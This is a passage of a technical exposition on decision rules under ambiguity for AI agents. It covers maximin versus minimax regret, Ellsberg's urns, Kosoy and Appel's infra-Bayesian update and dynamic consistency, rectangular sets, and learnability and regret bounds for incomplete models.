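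The theorem shows that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but it assumes uncertainty aversion, so it doesn't show that agents ought to be cautious. It also gives little guidance on where the set C should come from. C is derived from the agent's preferences, so an agent that ignores most of the distributions compatible with its evidence can still satisfy every axiom. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral with respect to a semimeasure also satisfies them, with the semimeasure's core as its set, but the axioms allow other sets.

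Gilboa and Schmeidler also relate their result to Abraham Wald's view that preparing for the worst is generally reasonable when a prior does not exist or is unknown. They note that their theorem concerns Wald's rule, not Savage's minimax regret.

Kosoy defends maximin on different grounds, as a way to obtain guarantees. If the true environment is in the set, a policy by definition earns at least its lower expectation on average, so a designer who wants a guarantee can choose the policy with the highest one. Kosoy has also said that, by an unpublished theorem, almost any guarantee one might want from a policy can be expressed as a maximin problem if the models can be more general than credal sets. Her argument doesn't require the agent to dislike uncertainty.

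### What minimax regret gives up

By contrast, an agent that uses minimax regret and can't randomise bets on black from urn B rather than taking the sure $30. Its largest regret from betting is $30, if the urn holds no black balls, whereas its largest regret from taking the sure $30 is $70, if all the balls are black.

When the coin then replaces half of each option with a bet on red, the largest regrets fall to $15 and $35, and the agent still prefers black. In general, mixing every available option with the same act h adds the same amount to all of them in each state, including the best one, so h cancels out of the regrets. The regrets all shrink by the same factor and keep their order. Minimax regret therefore satisfies the independence axiom that maximin violates, as long as the mixing applies to every option at once.

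This condition matters because regret depends on which options are available. Suppose there are two states, and the agent has to pick one option without randomising. Option a pays 6 in the first state and 0 in the second, and option b pays 0 and 4. If these are the only options, a has a largest regret of 4 and b has one of 6, so the agent picks a. Now add an option c that pays −3 and 9:

| Option | Payoffs | Largest regret, with a and b available | Largest regret, with c available too |
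|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6, 0 | 4 | 9 |
| b | 0, 4 | 6 | 6 |
| c | −3, 9 | – | 9 |

Adding c makes the agent switch from a to b, even though it doesn't want c. This cannot happen under expected utility or maximin, because both give each option a value that doesn't depend on the others. Bonanno credits John Milnor (1954), Clemens Puppe and Karl Schlag (2009) and Jörg Stoye (2011) with axioms for minimax regret, and any such axioms have to allow reversals like this one.

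Defenders of the rule can say that c raises the most the agent could earn in the second state from 4 to 9, so an option that pays nothing there now forgoes 9 instead of 4. Critics can reply that a and b still pay what they did before, and that the agent gains nothing from an opportunity it declines.

The effect takes a different form if the agent can randomise. With only a and b available, it picks a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, so its largest regret is 2.4. When c becomes available, it picks a and c with probability 0.5 each and never picks b.

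An agent that acts over time chooses among policies, so under minimax regret an extra action can change how it uses the actions it already had. A bird that follows this rule might switch from the left lever to the middle one because somebody installed a lever on the right, even if it never steps on the new one. The available policies also change as time passes, because the agent can't undo its past actions. This is one reason an agent that reapplies minimax regret after each observation may abandon its plan.

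### The Bayes-Savage agent

Kosoy first combined incomplete models with minimax regret, and she called the result a Bayes-Savage agent. The agent mixes its incomplete models by weight into a single set Φ, and then picks the strategy

arg max_s min_{μ ∈ Φ} (E_μ[u(s, w)] − max_t E_μ[u(t, w)])

where s can be random. The expression in brackets is minus the regret, so maximising its minimum is the same as minimising the largest regret. If every model on the list is complete, Φ contains a single distribution, and the agent maximises expected utility as AIXI does. With the universal incomplete prior as Φ, it becomes Kosoy's counterpart of AIXI.

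The rule also describes a game. An opponent, whom Kosoy calls Metanoia, picks a distribution from Φ to try to maximise the agent's regret, while the agent tries to maximise its utility. A Bayes-Savage agent plays its part of a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. The equilibria stay the same if the agent tries to minimise its regret instead, because the benchmark in the regret depends only on the opponent's choice.

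In the choice between the two arms, the opponent picks the chances 0.7 and 0.4 for arms 1 and 2 with probability 5/8, and 0.3 and 0.8 with probability 3/8. Both arms then give an average reward of 0.55, so the agent can't gain by favouring either arm. If the agent takes arm 1 with probability 3/8, its regret is 0.1875 under both pairs of chances, so the opponent can't gain by favouring either pair.

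The opponent has to choose between the two environments at random here. If it instead picked their average, which is also in the set, both arms would give a reward with probability 0.55, and the agent would have no regret whatever it did. Regret would then compare the agent with somebody who knows only that both arms have this probability, whereas when the opponent chooses at random, it compares the agent with somebody who knows which environment the opponent chose.

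If the game has many steps, the equilibrium doesn't fully determine the agent's behaviour. When the agent sees something that could not have happened in any of the environments the opponent actually uses, it may act badly from then on. This is allowed even if the agent would lose a lot of utility in some other environment, as long as its regret there stays below the maximum. Kosoy therefore proposed stronger conditions from game theory, such as proper equilibrium, in which players must also respond sensibly to moves that should never occur. She left the details for later, and she hoped, but did not prove, that the agent would have strong guarantees about play against other agents.

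Minimax regret can also be rewritten as maximin. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rule maximises the minimum over all environments ν in Φ of

V(π, ν) + [1 − max_π′ V(π′, ν)]

The part in square brackets is a bonus that is the same for every policy in a given environment. It is larger in environments where even the best policy earns little. In the choice between the arms, the bonus is 0.2 when the chances are 0.3 and 0.8, and 0.3 when they are 0.7 and 0.4. With the bonus included, the agent that takes arm 1 with chance 3/8 has a guarantee of 0.8125, which is 1 minus its largest regret.

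The agent that Aryal and colleagues built stores a constant for each corner of its set and adds it to the expected value. The bonus could serve as this constant. Kosoy notes that this reduction requires hypotheses that depend on the agent's utility function. A hypothesis with a bonus is no longer just a claim about the world. The bonus also depends on which policies are available, so the reduction does not remove the dependence on the menu.

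### Can a maximin agent play a bandit?

Kosoy originally preferred minimax regret because maximin seemed unable to handle even ordinary bandits, in which each arm has a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward. Suppose a bandit has two arms, whose chances could be (0, 0), (0.6, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.6). An agent that tries both arms for a while can tell which possibility is true. But if all three belong to one set, every policy has a guaranteed reward of 0, because the chances could be (0, 0). Maximin therefore rates all policies equally, whether they learn which arm is better, always take the same arm or toss a coin at every step.

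If the agent chooses its whole policy in advance, this is still true after it has seen an arm give a reward. The policy's worst case is still the environment where neither arm gives a reward, and what the agent would do after a reward makes no difference there. Kosoy called a maximin agent's behaviour undefined in this sense.

Minimax regret doesn't have this problem. No policy has any regret in the environment where neither arm ever pays, so the choice depends on the other two environments. Always taking the same arm has a regret of 0.4 per step in one of them, and tossing a coin has a regret of 0.2 per step in both. The regret per step approaches zero for a policy that tries each arm, compares the results and then mostly takes the better one. Kosoy expected minimax regret to behave much like the upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard method that takes the arm whose chance of paying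 could still plausibly be the highest.

She later adopted maximin herself. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a prior over incomplete models and applies maximin within each one, so the three possibilities no longer have to share a set. Suppose each is a separate hypothesis with weight 1/3. The value of a policy is then the weighted sum of its guarantees under the three hypotheses:

- learning which arm is better: (0 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4 per step, in the long run
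- always taking the same arm: (0 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.27 per step

The hopeless hypothesis adds 0 to both, as does a model that allows every environment, so it doesn't affect the choice. A hypothesis that everything will be wonderful whatever the agent does would have no effect for the same reason.

In this example each hypothesis is a single environment, so the agent is Bayesian and handles its uncertainty with the weights alone. But the argument also holds when hypotheses contain more than one environment. Suppose the first hypothesis contains every environment, the second contains every environment where arm 1 pays with a chance of at least 0.6 at every step, and the third is the same for arm 2. An agent can take arm 1 for as long as its average payoff stays close to 0.6 or above, and otherwise switch to arm 2. In the long run this guarantees about 0.6 per step under both the second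 and the third hypothesis, for a weighted value of 0.4 again. Always taking the same arm is now worth only 0.2, because an arm may pay nothing under a hypothesis that doesn't constrain it.

Hypotheses that are only nearly hopeless can still influence the agent, but much less than they would in a single set. For example, the agent facing the three original possibilities might also have the option of resting, which always gives a reward of 0.05. If all three possibilities are in one set, a maximin agent rests forever, because every other policy guarantees less. If each possibility has its own weight, resting is still worth 0.05, but learning is worth about 0.4. The 0.05 from resting under the hopeless hypothesis adds less than 0.02 to resting's weighted value.

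The reply therefore works only if the prior includes some hypotheses that rule out the case where both arms stop giving rewards forever. If every hypothesis allowed that case, the weights would make no difference, and every policy except resting would again guarantee nothing. Kosoy says her agents assume the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable. Which collections of hypotheses an agent can learn from is a further question.

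Minimax regret has a similar weakness, because some environments cause regret that no policy can avoid. For example, suppose the set contains the two arms with chances (0.6, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.6), along with Hutter's heaven and hell environments, where the first action decides all later rewards. The lowest possible worst-case regret is then one half, which the agent gets by tossing a fair coin for its first action. Its regret in the first two environments can never exceed 0.4, even if it takes the worse arm forever. Any policy that starts with the coin toss therefore counts as optimal, whether or not it learns afterwards. Separate weights help here too, because the agent's loss from failing to learn is then added to the unavoidable loss.

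## How can the agent learn something and still keep to its plan?

An agent can choose its whole policy before it observes anything, or it can update its beliefs after each percept and then choose its next action. AIXI takes the same actions either way. An update with this property is dynamically consistent, which means that if an agent plans to take an action after some observation, it still prefers that action once the observation comes. With a credal set and the maximin rule, the most obvious update isn't dynamically consistent.

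### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Ellsberg also described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ball. If the ball is yellow, the agent gets a payoff of 1 whatever it does. Otherwise the agent hears "not yellow", bets on red or black, and gets 1 if the bet is right.

Let p be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3 and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − p. Before the draw, the two plans are worth:

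- bet on black: p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3
- bet on red: 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p, which is at least 1/3

Maximin picks black. That plan is a hedge, because if there are few black balls, there are many yellow ones.

Suppose the agent hears "not yellow" and conditions every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The probability of black becomes p/(1/3 + p), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. Betting on red now guarantees at least a 1/3 chance of winning, while betting on black guarantees nothing, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red. An agent that can randomise also abandons the plan, because it prefers to toss a coin to choose between the two bets. The examples below leave out randomising until the discussion of minimax regret.

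An agent that always switches is in effect following the red plan, which guaranteed only 1/3 from the start. If it could foresee the switch, it would give up almost 1/3 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow, because without that information it would keep its bet on black.

### Why AIXI keeps to its plan

In a single environment, the value of a policy splits at any history h:

value of the policy = value from histories that avoid h + P(h) × value after h

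A change in what the policy does after h affects only the last factor, so the policy that is best from the start must also be best after h, if h has positive probability. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, trace the consistency of expected utility to this kind of decomposition. Conversely, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that an agent with a single distribution must update by Bayes' rule to keep to its plans. AIXI's missing probability doesn't change this, because it counts as zero reward and adds nothing to either part.

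With a credal set, the value from histories that avoid h and the probability P(h) both vary from one distribution to another. If the urn has no black balls, yellow contributes 2/3 to every plan, and "not yellow" has probability 1/3. If it has no yellow balls, yellow contributes nothing, and "not yellow" is certain. Conditioning discards both numbers. The urn without black balls did little harm to the black plan while the yellow payments counted, but once conditioning removes those payments, that urn becomes the plan's worst case.

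A variation from Hanany and Klibanoff shows that an update rule can't always keep the agent to its plan if the rule ignores what yellow would have paid. Suppose yellow pays nothing. Before the draw, red now guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees 0, so the agent plans to bet on red. After "not yellow", its situation looks the same as it did when yellow paid 1. A rule that ignores yellow's payoff must therefore lead to the same bet in both cases, which breaks one of the plans. Conditioning every distribution leads to red both times. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability. Here that leaves the urn without yellow balls, so the agent bets on black both times.

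Whether a payment the agent can no longer receive should influence its bet depends on what the guarantee is for. Suppose the agent plays 900 rounds, and an opponent fills the urn each time. A policy of betting on black wins whenever the ball isn't red, which is about 600 times however the opponent fills the urn. A policy of betting on red may win only about 300 times. The yellow payments therefore matter to a designer who wants the agent to do well over all the rounds. Somebody who cares only about the present bet has no such reason to stay with black.

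### Fixing the policy in advance

Kosoy's solution for Bayes-Savage agents was to choose the whole policy at the start and never reconsider it. On the AXRP podcast, she notes that a maximin agent with a credal set can do the same. The agent still learns, because its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations.

Planning this way takes more computation. With two actions and two possible percepts, an agent that acts ten times has 1,023 possible decision points and about 10³⁰⁸ deterministic policies. A good algorithm wouldn't try them all. A Bayesian agent can start from the last decision and work backwards, but a maximin agent may be unable to settle one decision without considering what it would do in branches where that decision never arises. Kosoy expected that practical agents would have to ignore some of the connections between distant branches.

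### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy later developed a consistent update with Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor. It attaches two numbers to each distribution, to record what conditioning throws away. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is an offset. It gives a utility function f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b

Kosoy explains on AXRP that the scale records how probable the current branch was at the start, and the offset records the expected utility in the other branches.

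An infradistribution Ψ is a closed convex set of affine measures, with the lower expectation

E_Ψ[f] = min over (λμ, b) in Ψ of (λ · E_μ[f] + b)

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the set must satisfy E_Ψ[0] = 0 and E_Ψ[1] = 1, so that a constant utility of 0 or 1 keeps its value. The full definition adds technical conditions and allows measures with negative parts, but these don't affect the final results. A credal set is the special case where every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. Kosoy prefers to describe an infradistribution, equivalently, as a rule that assigns a value to each utility function. This rule only has to be concave, rather than linear as it is for a probability distribution, so the value of an average of two functions can exceed the average of their values.

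Suppose the agent observes an event L, and let g be the utility it would have received if L had not happened. The update has three steps:

1. In each affine measure, remove the part of λμ that lies outside L, without rescaling the rest.
2. Add the expected utility of the removed part, λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · g], to the offset b. Here L stands for 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Normalise the set by subtracting E[0] from every offset and then dividing every measure and offset by E[1] − E[0]. Both expectations are those of the set after step 2.

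In the urn, it is enough to update the two extreme distributions:

| After "not yellow" | No black balls | No yellow balls | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure left on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Measure left on black | 0 | 2/3 | |
| Offset from yellow | 2/3 | 0 | |
| Value of betting on black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Value of betting on red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Black again guarantees 2/3 and red 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. Step 3 changes nothing here, because the set is already normalised.

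If yellow pays nothing, both offsets are 0. Black then guarantees 0 and red guarantees 1/3, so the agent bets on red, again as planned. E[1] is 1/3, so step 3 triples all the values, which gives red a value of 1. The normalised values are no longer expected payoffs, but they rank the bets in the same order.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, uses an example to show that the scale alone isn't enough. An agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

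The agent's best deterministic plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees 0.5. Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so their scales are equal. If the agent only conditions on heads, each answer gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it has no reason to follow its plan. The offsets add the value of the tails branch, where the agent would have said "tails". That branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these offsets added, and before normalisation, saying "tails" now guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25.

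But if the agent had been committed to saying "heads" after tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and the better answer after heads would be "heads". So the agent can apply the update only if it knows what it would have done in the branch that didn't happen. The update keeps an existing plan consistent, but the agent still has to make that plan.

### How the update treats models and their weights

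If the set contains only one distribution μ, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. After step 2, the measure is the part of μ inside L and the offset is a number c, so E[0] = c and E[1] = μ(L) + c. Step 3 subtracts c and divides by μ(L), which cancels the payoff g and leaves μ conditioned on L with an offset of 0. If the set contains several distributions, step 3 subtracts the same amount from every offset, so the differences between the offsets remain.

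Aryal and colleagues checked this special case in four two-armed bandits, where an infra-Bayesian agent with a single affine measure behaved exactly like a Bayesian one. They also note that steps 1 and 2 are linear, so these steps create no new corners and the agent only has to update its stored ones. Their program handles only problems where the agent faces the same choice each time, and they leave planning over several steps to future work.

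An agent with a prior over incomplete models must also update the models' weights. The prior's lower expectation is the weighted average of the models' lower expectations, so step 3 multiplies each model's weight by that model's E[1] − E[0] and then rescales the weights. For a complete model, this difference is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. For an incomplete model, the difference also varies with g, and it measures how much the guarantee depends on what happens after the observation.

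Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the incomplete model of the urn above and to a complete model with 30 balls of each colour. For the complete model, the difference is 2/3 whatever yellow pays. For the incomplete model, the difference is 1 if yellow pays 1, so observing "not yellow" raises its weight from 1/2 to 0.6. If yellow pays nothing, the difference is 1/3, and the same observation lowers its weight to 1/3. An observation can therefore raise or lower a model's weight depending on what the agent would have received otherwise.

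AIXI's updated beliefs depend only on its prior and its history, but two infra-Bayesian agents with the same prior and history may have different beliefs because their goals differ. An infra-Bayesian agent whose goals change can't reuse its current beliefs, because their offsets and weights contain payoffs measured by the old goals.

Kosoy acknowledges that an equivalent update appears in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. Hanany and Klibanoff achieve consistency without affine measures, by conditioning only some of the distributions in the set. For example, if yellow pays 1, an agent that learns "not yellow" can keep the distributions under which black is at least as likely as red. If yellow pays nothing, it can keep those under which red is at least as likely as black.

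Hanany and Klibanoff use a third option to show that the agent's beliefs must depend on the payoffs if it is to keep to its plans. A belief in even odds seems to work in both cases when the agent can bet only on red or black, so they add an option that pays 19/36 if the ball is either colour. Before the draw, the agent still prefers its original plans. But with even odds after "not yellow", a bet on either colour is worth only 1/2, so the agent would take the new option. To keep to its plans, it has to give black a probability of at least 19/36 when yellow pays 1, and red at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing, and no single distribution satisfies both.

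### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider instead keep the simple update and restrict the sets. Their condition is rectangularity, the assumption that also makes planning in robust Markov decision processes manageable. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that takes its probabilities for the next observation from one member and its probabilities for what follows from other members, possibly a different one after each observation. An imagined opponent could then choose the worst probabilities step by step and do as well as if it chose a whole distribution at the start. If the reward comes only at the end, the guarantee after a history h is

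V(h) = min_m Σ_e m(e) · V(he)

where m ranges over the allowed probabilities for the next observation e. The agent can therefore work backwards from the end.

Epstein and Schneider prove that if a maximin agent ignores payoffs in excluded branches, it keeps to its plans exactly when its set of distributions is rectangular and it conditions every distribution in the set. They assume that every distribution in the set gives each possible event a positive probability.

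The urn's set isn't rectangular. One member has no yellow balls, so "not yellow" is certain. Another has no black balls, so red is certain after "not yellow". A rectangular set that contains both must also contain their combination, an urn with only red balls, even though the agent knows that only a third of the balls are red. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes this kind of enlargement as adding experts to a panel until the set is rectangular. A new expert might agree with one colleague about the next observation and with another about everything after it.

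The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one allows any chance of red from 1/9 to 1. The three methods compare as follows:

| Guarantee when yellow pays 1 | Black, in advance | Red, in advance | Black, after "not yellow" | Red, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition every distribution | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Enlarge the set, then condition | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

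With the enlarged set, the agent keeps to its plan only because it plans to bet on red from the start, which means giving up a real guarantee of 2/3. Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in their own version of the urn and conclude that consistency can be problematic in some settings.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because the probability of red is exactly 1/3 however the remaining probability is divided between the other two colours.

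Epstein and Schneider say that in many problems the natural description is already rectangular. One of their examples is a quantity that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The agent might know only that the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 every time. Describing the next step in this way for every history determines a unique rectangular set.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin has a fixed bias, with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest rectangular set that contains all such coins lets the bias change at every toss, so after a thousand tosses the range for the next one is still 0.4 to 0.6. A modeller can specify ranges that narrow as evidence comes in, but must then decide how fast the agent learns. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead assign weights to several narrower ranges and use the evidence to update those weights, although the resulting mixture may not be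 rectangular.

### An update for minimax regret

Minimax regret has the same problem with conditioning, for a slightly different reason. In the urn, the payment for yellow is the same under every plan, so it doesn't affect the regret. The black plan has a regret of 1/3 if there are no black balls, and so does the red plan if there are no yellow balls. An agent that can randomise therefore plans to toss a fair coin to choose between them, which limits its regret to 1/6.

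When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, conditioning raises the regret of betting on black in the urn without black balls from 1/3 to 1. The regret of betting on red in the urn without yellow balls stays at 1/3. The agent therefore bets on red with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, because conditioning ignores that "not yellow" was unlikely if there were no black balls. If the agent multiplies each regret by the probability that the urn's distribution gave to the observation, both regrets are 1/3 again, and it tosses a fair coin as planned.

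In general, the agent needs an offset too, because its choices in other branches may also cause regret. The infra-Bayesian update can handle this if the agent first turns minimax regret into maximin by giving each distribution μ an initial offset of 1 − max_π V(π, μ). In the urn, this offset is 0 if there are no black balls and 1/3 if there are no yellow ones. With these offsets, the update again leads the agent to toss a fair coin, with a guarantee of 5/6, which is 1 minus its largest regret.

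A comparable update therefore exists, but it requires the agent to know how well the best policy would do under each distribution before it observes anything. The agent must also keep comparing itself with policies it can no longer follow, because dropping them could change its choice.

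## What guarantees can be proved for agents that use sets of environments?

An agent that keeps to its plan perfectly may still have a bad plan, so a designer also needs to know how much reward the agent will earn. For incomplete models, a natural target is that if the true environment belongs to the set of some model in the agent's prior, the agent should eventually earn at least as much reward as the best policy could guarantee under that model.

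### A lower target that is easier to reach

In the earlier example with two arms, each arm's chance of giving a reward can change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The best guarantee is 0.4 per step, from always taking arm 2. If the chances happen to be 0.7 and 0.4 at every step, an agent that always takes arm 2 earns 0.4 per step and reaches the target, even though an agent that knew the environment would earn 0.7 from arm 1.

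The lower target helps because the model only has to be true, not complete. The agent can rely on its 0.4 even if none of its hypotheses describes how the chances change, and even if someone who knows its policy chooses those chances to hurt it.

Adding models to the list can raise the target, because several incomplete models can be true at once and the agent has to reach the highest guarantee that any true model on its list allows. If the list also includes a model in which arm 1 pays with probability at least 0.65 on every step, that model is true here as well, and the agent has to earn 0.65 per step in the long run.

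Write V(π, M) for the lowest value of policy π in any environment of the model M. The regret of π against M is then

Regret(π, M) = max_π′ V(π′, M) − V(π, M)

If M contains a single environment, this is ordinary regret. If M contains more than one, it compares two guarantees, whereas Savage's rule compares the policy with the best policy for each environment separately.

### Which classes of models can an agent learn?

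David Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, sets the definitions for environments and for incomplete models side by side. In both cases the discount weight of each step is γ times that of the step before. An agent with γ = 0.9 looks roughly ten steps ahead, and one with γ = 0.999 roughly a thousand. A class of incomplete models is learnable if there are policies π_γ, one for each γ, such that for every model M in the class

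Regret(π_γ, M) → 0 as γ → 1

The limit runs over increasingly patient agents, not over the life of one agent. A very patient agent can explore for a long time with little loss, because the exploration is a small part of its life. The definition therefore implies nothing about an agent with a fixed γ, such as the bird that stopped trying the right lever.

Traps prevent learning here just as they do for AIXI. A single environment is also an incomplete model, so Hutter's heaven and hell example still applies, however patient the agent is. Kosoy's universal incomplete prior gives positive weight to both environments in the example, so no policy can learn every model in that prior. Matolcsi regards traps as an open problem for both theories, and one that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve. Some guarantees hold despite traps if the agent has a mentor, but they depend on the mentor.

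Classes without traps are often learnable. One example is any class of bandits in which each action has its own fixed credal set of observations. The agent can learn such a class by usually taking the action with the highest average reward so far and trying the others less and less often, but without ever stopping.

To see why this works, suppose the true model guarantees a reward of 0.6 per step from arm 1 and doesn't constrain arm 2. An adversary who knows the agent's policy could make arm 2 give a reward of 1 on its first 600 tries and 0 after that. The agent stays with arm 2 until its average falls to 0.6, which takes 1,000 tries, and then moves to arm 1, so it still earns 0.6 per step. The adversary gains nothing by luring the agent to arm 2, because it has to give the high rewards first.

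Matolcsi also reports a more general theorem by Kosoy for models with finitely many hidden states. Such a model constrains the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and the action. A class of these models is learnable if each one is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the environment does within the constraints. Like Hutter's ergodicity condition, this assumption rules out traps.

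An infra-Bayesian agent will learn a countable learnable class if it gives every model in the class a positive weight. The proof uses the same argument as Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies, with guarantees in place of values.

### Nature picks from a convex set

Learnability only concerns the limit. Appel and Kosoy study how fast an agent's losses can shrink, for an agent that makes T decisions. There is a known class H of models, and each model M assigns every action a convex set M(a) of distributions over observations. One of the models is true, but the agent isn't told which. In each round:

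1. The agent chooses an action a, possibly at random.
2. Nature, meaning whatever decides the outcome, picks a distribution from M(a), where M is the true model. The choice can depend on the whole history.
3. The agent receives an observation o from this distribution and a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1.

One intended application is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people's behaviour is harder to predict and may depend on how the robot has treated them before. The robot's model can leave that behaviour unspecified.

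An "action" can also be a whole policy for an episode of many steps, with the record of the episode as the observation. The framework therefore covers episodic reinforcement learning. The same constraints apply at the start of every round, so no trap can last beyond the end of an episode.

Let f_M(a) be the guarantee of action a, the lowest expected reward that any distribution in M(a) gives. The regret of a policy π over T rounds is

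Regret(π, M, T) = max_θ ( T · max_a f_M(a) − E[r₁ + … + r_T] )

where θ ranges over all the ways nature can behave within M. Research on adversarial problems more often compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid this benchmark because Yi Tian and colleagues found a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

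### The decision-estimation coefficient

A good action either earns well or helps the agent find out which models are false. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how hard it is to do one or the other. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for complete models, and Appel and Kosoy adapted it to incomplete ones:

dec_ε(H, M̄) = min_p max_m Σ_M m(M) · [max_a f_M(a) − E_p f_M̄(a)]

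subject to Σ_M m(M) · E_p[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²

The terms are:

- M̄ is the agent's current estimate of what each action leads to. It can be a single distribution for each action.
- p gives the probability with which the agent takes each action, and E_p is the average over those actions.
- The square bracket is the best guarantee under model M minus the reward that the agent expects from p under its estimate. This is roughly what the agent loses per round if M is true.
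- D(M̄(a) → M(a)) is the distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution in M(a). It is zero if the estimate already satisfies M. The distance is Hellinger's, whose square for two distributions μ and ν is 1 − Σ_o √(μ(o)ν(o)).
- m gives weights to the models, with a total of at most 1. An imagined opponent chooses the weights to make the agent's loss as large as possible.
- ε² limits the weighted distance, so the opponent can give full weight only to models that the agent's actions would hardly distinguish from its estimate. A model at a squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of at most one half.

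For example, suppose H contains two models. In model 1, arm 1 always gives a reward with probability at least 0.6, and arm 2 is unconstrained. In model 2, the arms are swapped. The agent's estimate is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2, and ε² is 0.001.

| Agent's choice | Loss if either model is true | Squared distance to model 1 | Squared distance to model 2 | Largest weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
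| Always arm 1 | 0.10 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Arm 1 with chance 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.0046 | 0.0047 | 0.026 |

Arm 1 looks better, but an agent that always takes it never tests model 2, so the opponent can give that model full weight. If the agent takes arm 2 a tenth of the time, it expects to lose slightly more per round, but it would soon detect that its estimate conflicts with either model. This limits the opponent to a total weight of about 0.22. No other mixture of the two arms does noticeably better, so the coefficient for this estimate is about 0.026. The coefficient of the whole class, dec_ε(H), is the largest value over all possible estimates.

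### From the coefficient to a bound on regret

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm forms an estimate in each round, finds the probabilities p that achieve the minimum in the formula, and draws its action from them. It sets a model aside if the total squared distance between its estimates and that model grows too large. The regret against any true model M is at most

2T · dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

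Here β bounds the total squared distance between the estimates and the true model, and α bounds the total amount by which the estimates overstate the agent's rewards. Each bound fails with probability δ.

With complete models, accurate estimates can't be too optimistic for long, so α needs no separate treatment. If a model is incomplete, estimates can satisfy it and still stay too optimistic indefinitely. For example, suppose an arm pays at least 0.7 on average under the true model and actually pays 0.8, but the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction satisfies the model, yet the agent overestimates its reward in every round.

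Appel and Kosoy control both errors with a betting market like the one in Kosoy's earlier forecaster, with a bettor for each model. They add a pessimistic bettor, who makes money if the agent gets less reward than the market estimated. As before, the market sets its estimates so that no bettor can keep winning.

For a finite class, β is then at most ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of models. With a thousand models and δ = 0.01, this is about 12, regardless of the number of rounds. α grows in proportion to √T. If the class is infinite, the agent can choose finitely many models, widen each slightly so that together they cover the class, and run the market on the widened models.

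The coefficient also gives a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm. The two bounds don't match, as this comparison shows. It leaves out logarithms and the difficulty of estimation:

| As ε shrinks, the coefficient falls like | The algorithm's regret is at most of order | Some model forces a regret of at least order |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | the lower bound doesn't apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
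| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

Over a million rounds, T^(1/2) is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, so the gap is large. For complete models the known lower bound is much tighter. Still, the bounds separate problems an agent can learn at a reasonable speed from those it can't. If the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, then regret grows no faster than some power of T below 1. If the coefficient falls more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this.

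### Traffic lights and robust Markov decision processes

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, had already proved regret bounds for models that consist of linear constraints. In one of her examples, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the crossing road are fixed but unknown. Residents can divide their trips between beach and cinema differently each day, depending on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

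Ordinary bandit methods assume that each setting of the traffic lights has a fixed distribution of outcomes, which is false here. Adversarial methods let the outcomes vary but require rewards to depend on the settings in a regular way. This requirement might fail too, because drivers might change their habits abruptly once a red light lasts longer than a certain time. Kosoy's model constrains only the average outcomes. Her algorithm, a variant of the upper confidence bound method, has a total regret over T rounds of order √T (up to logarithmic factors), compared with the best fixed setting for the worst behaviour that the model allows.

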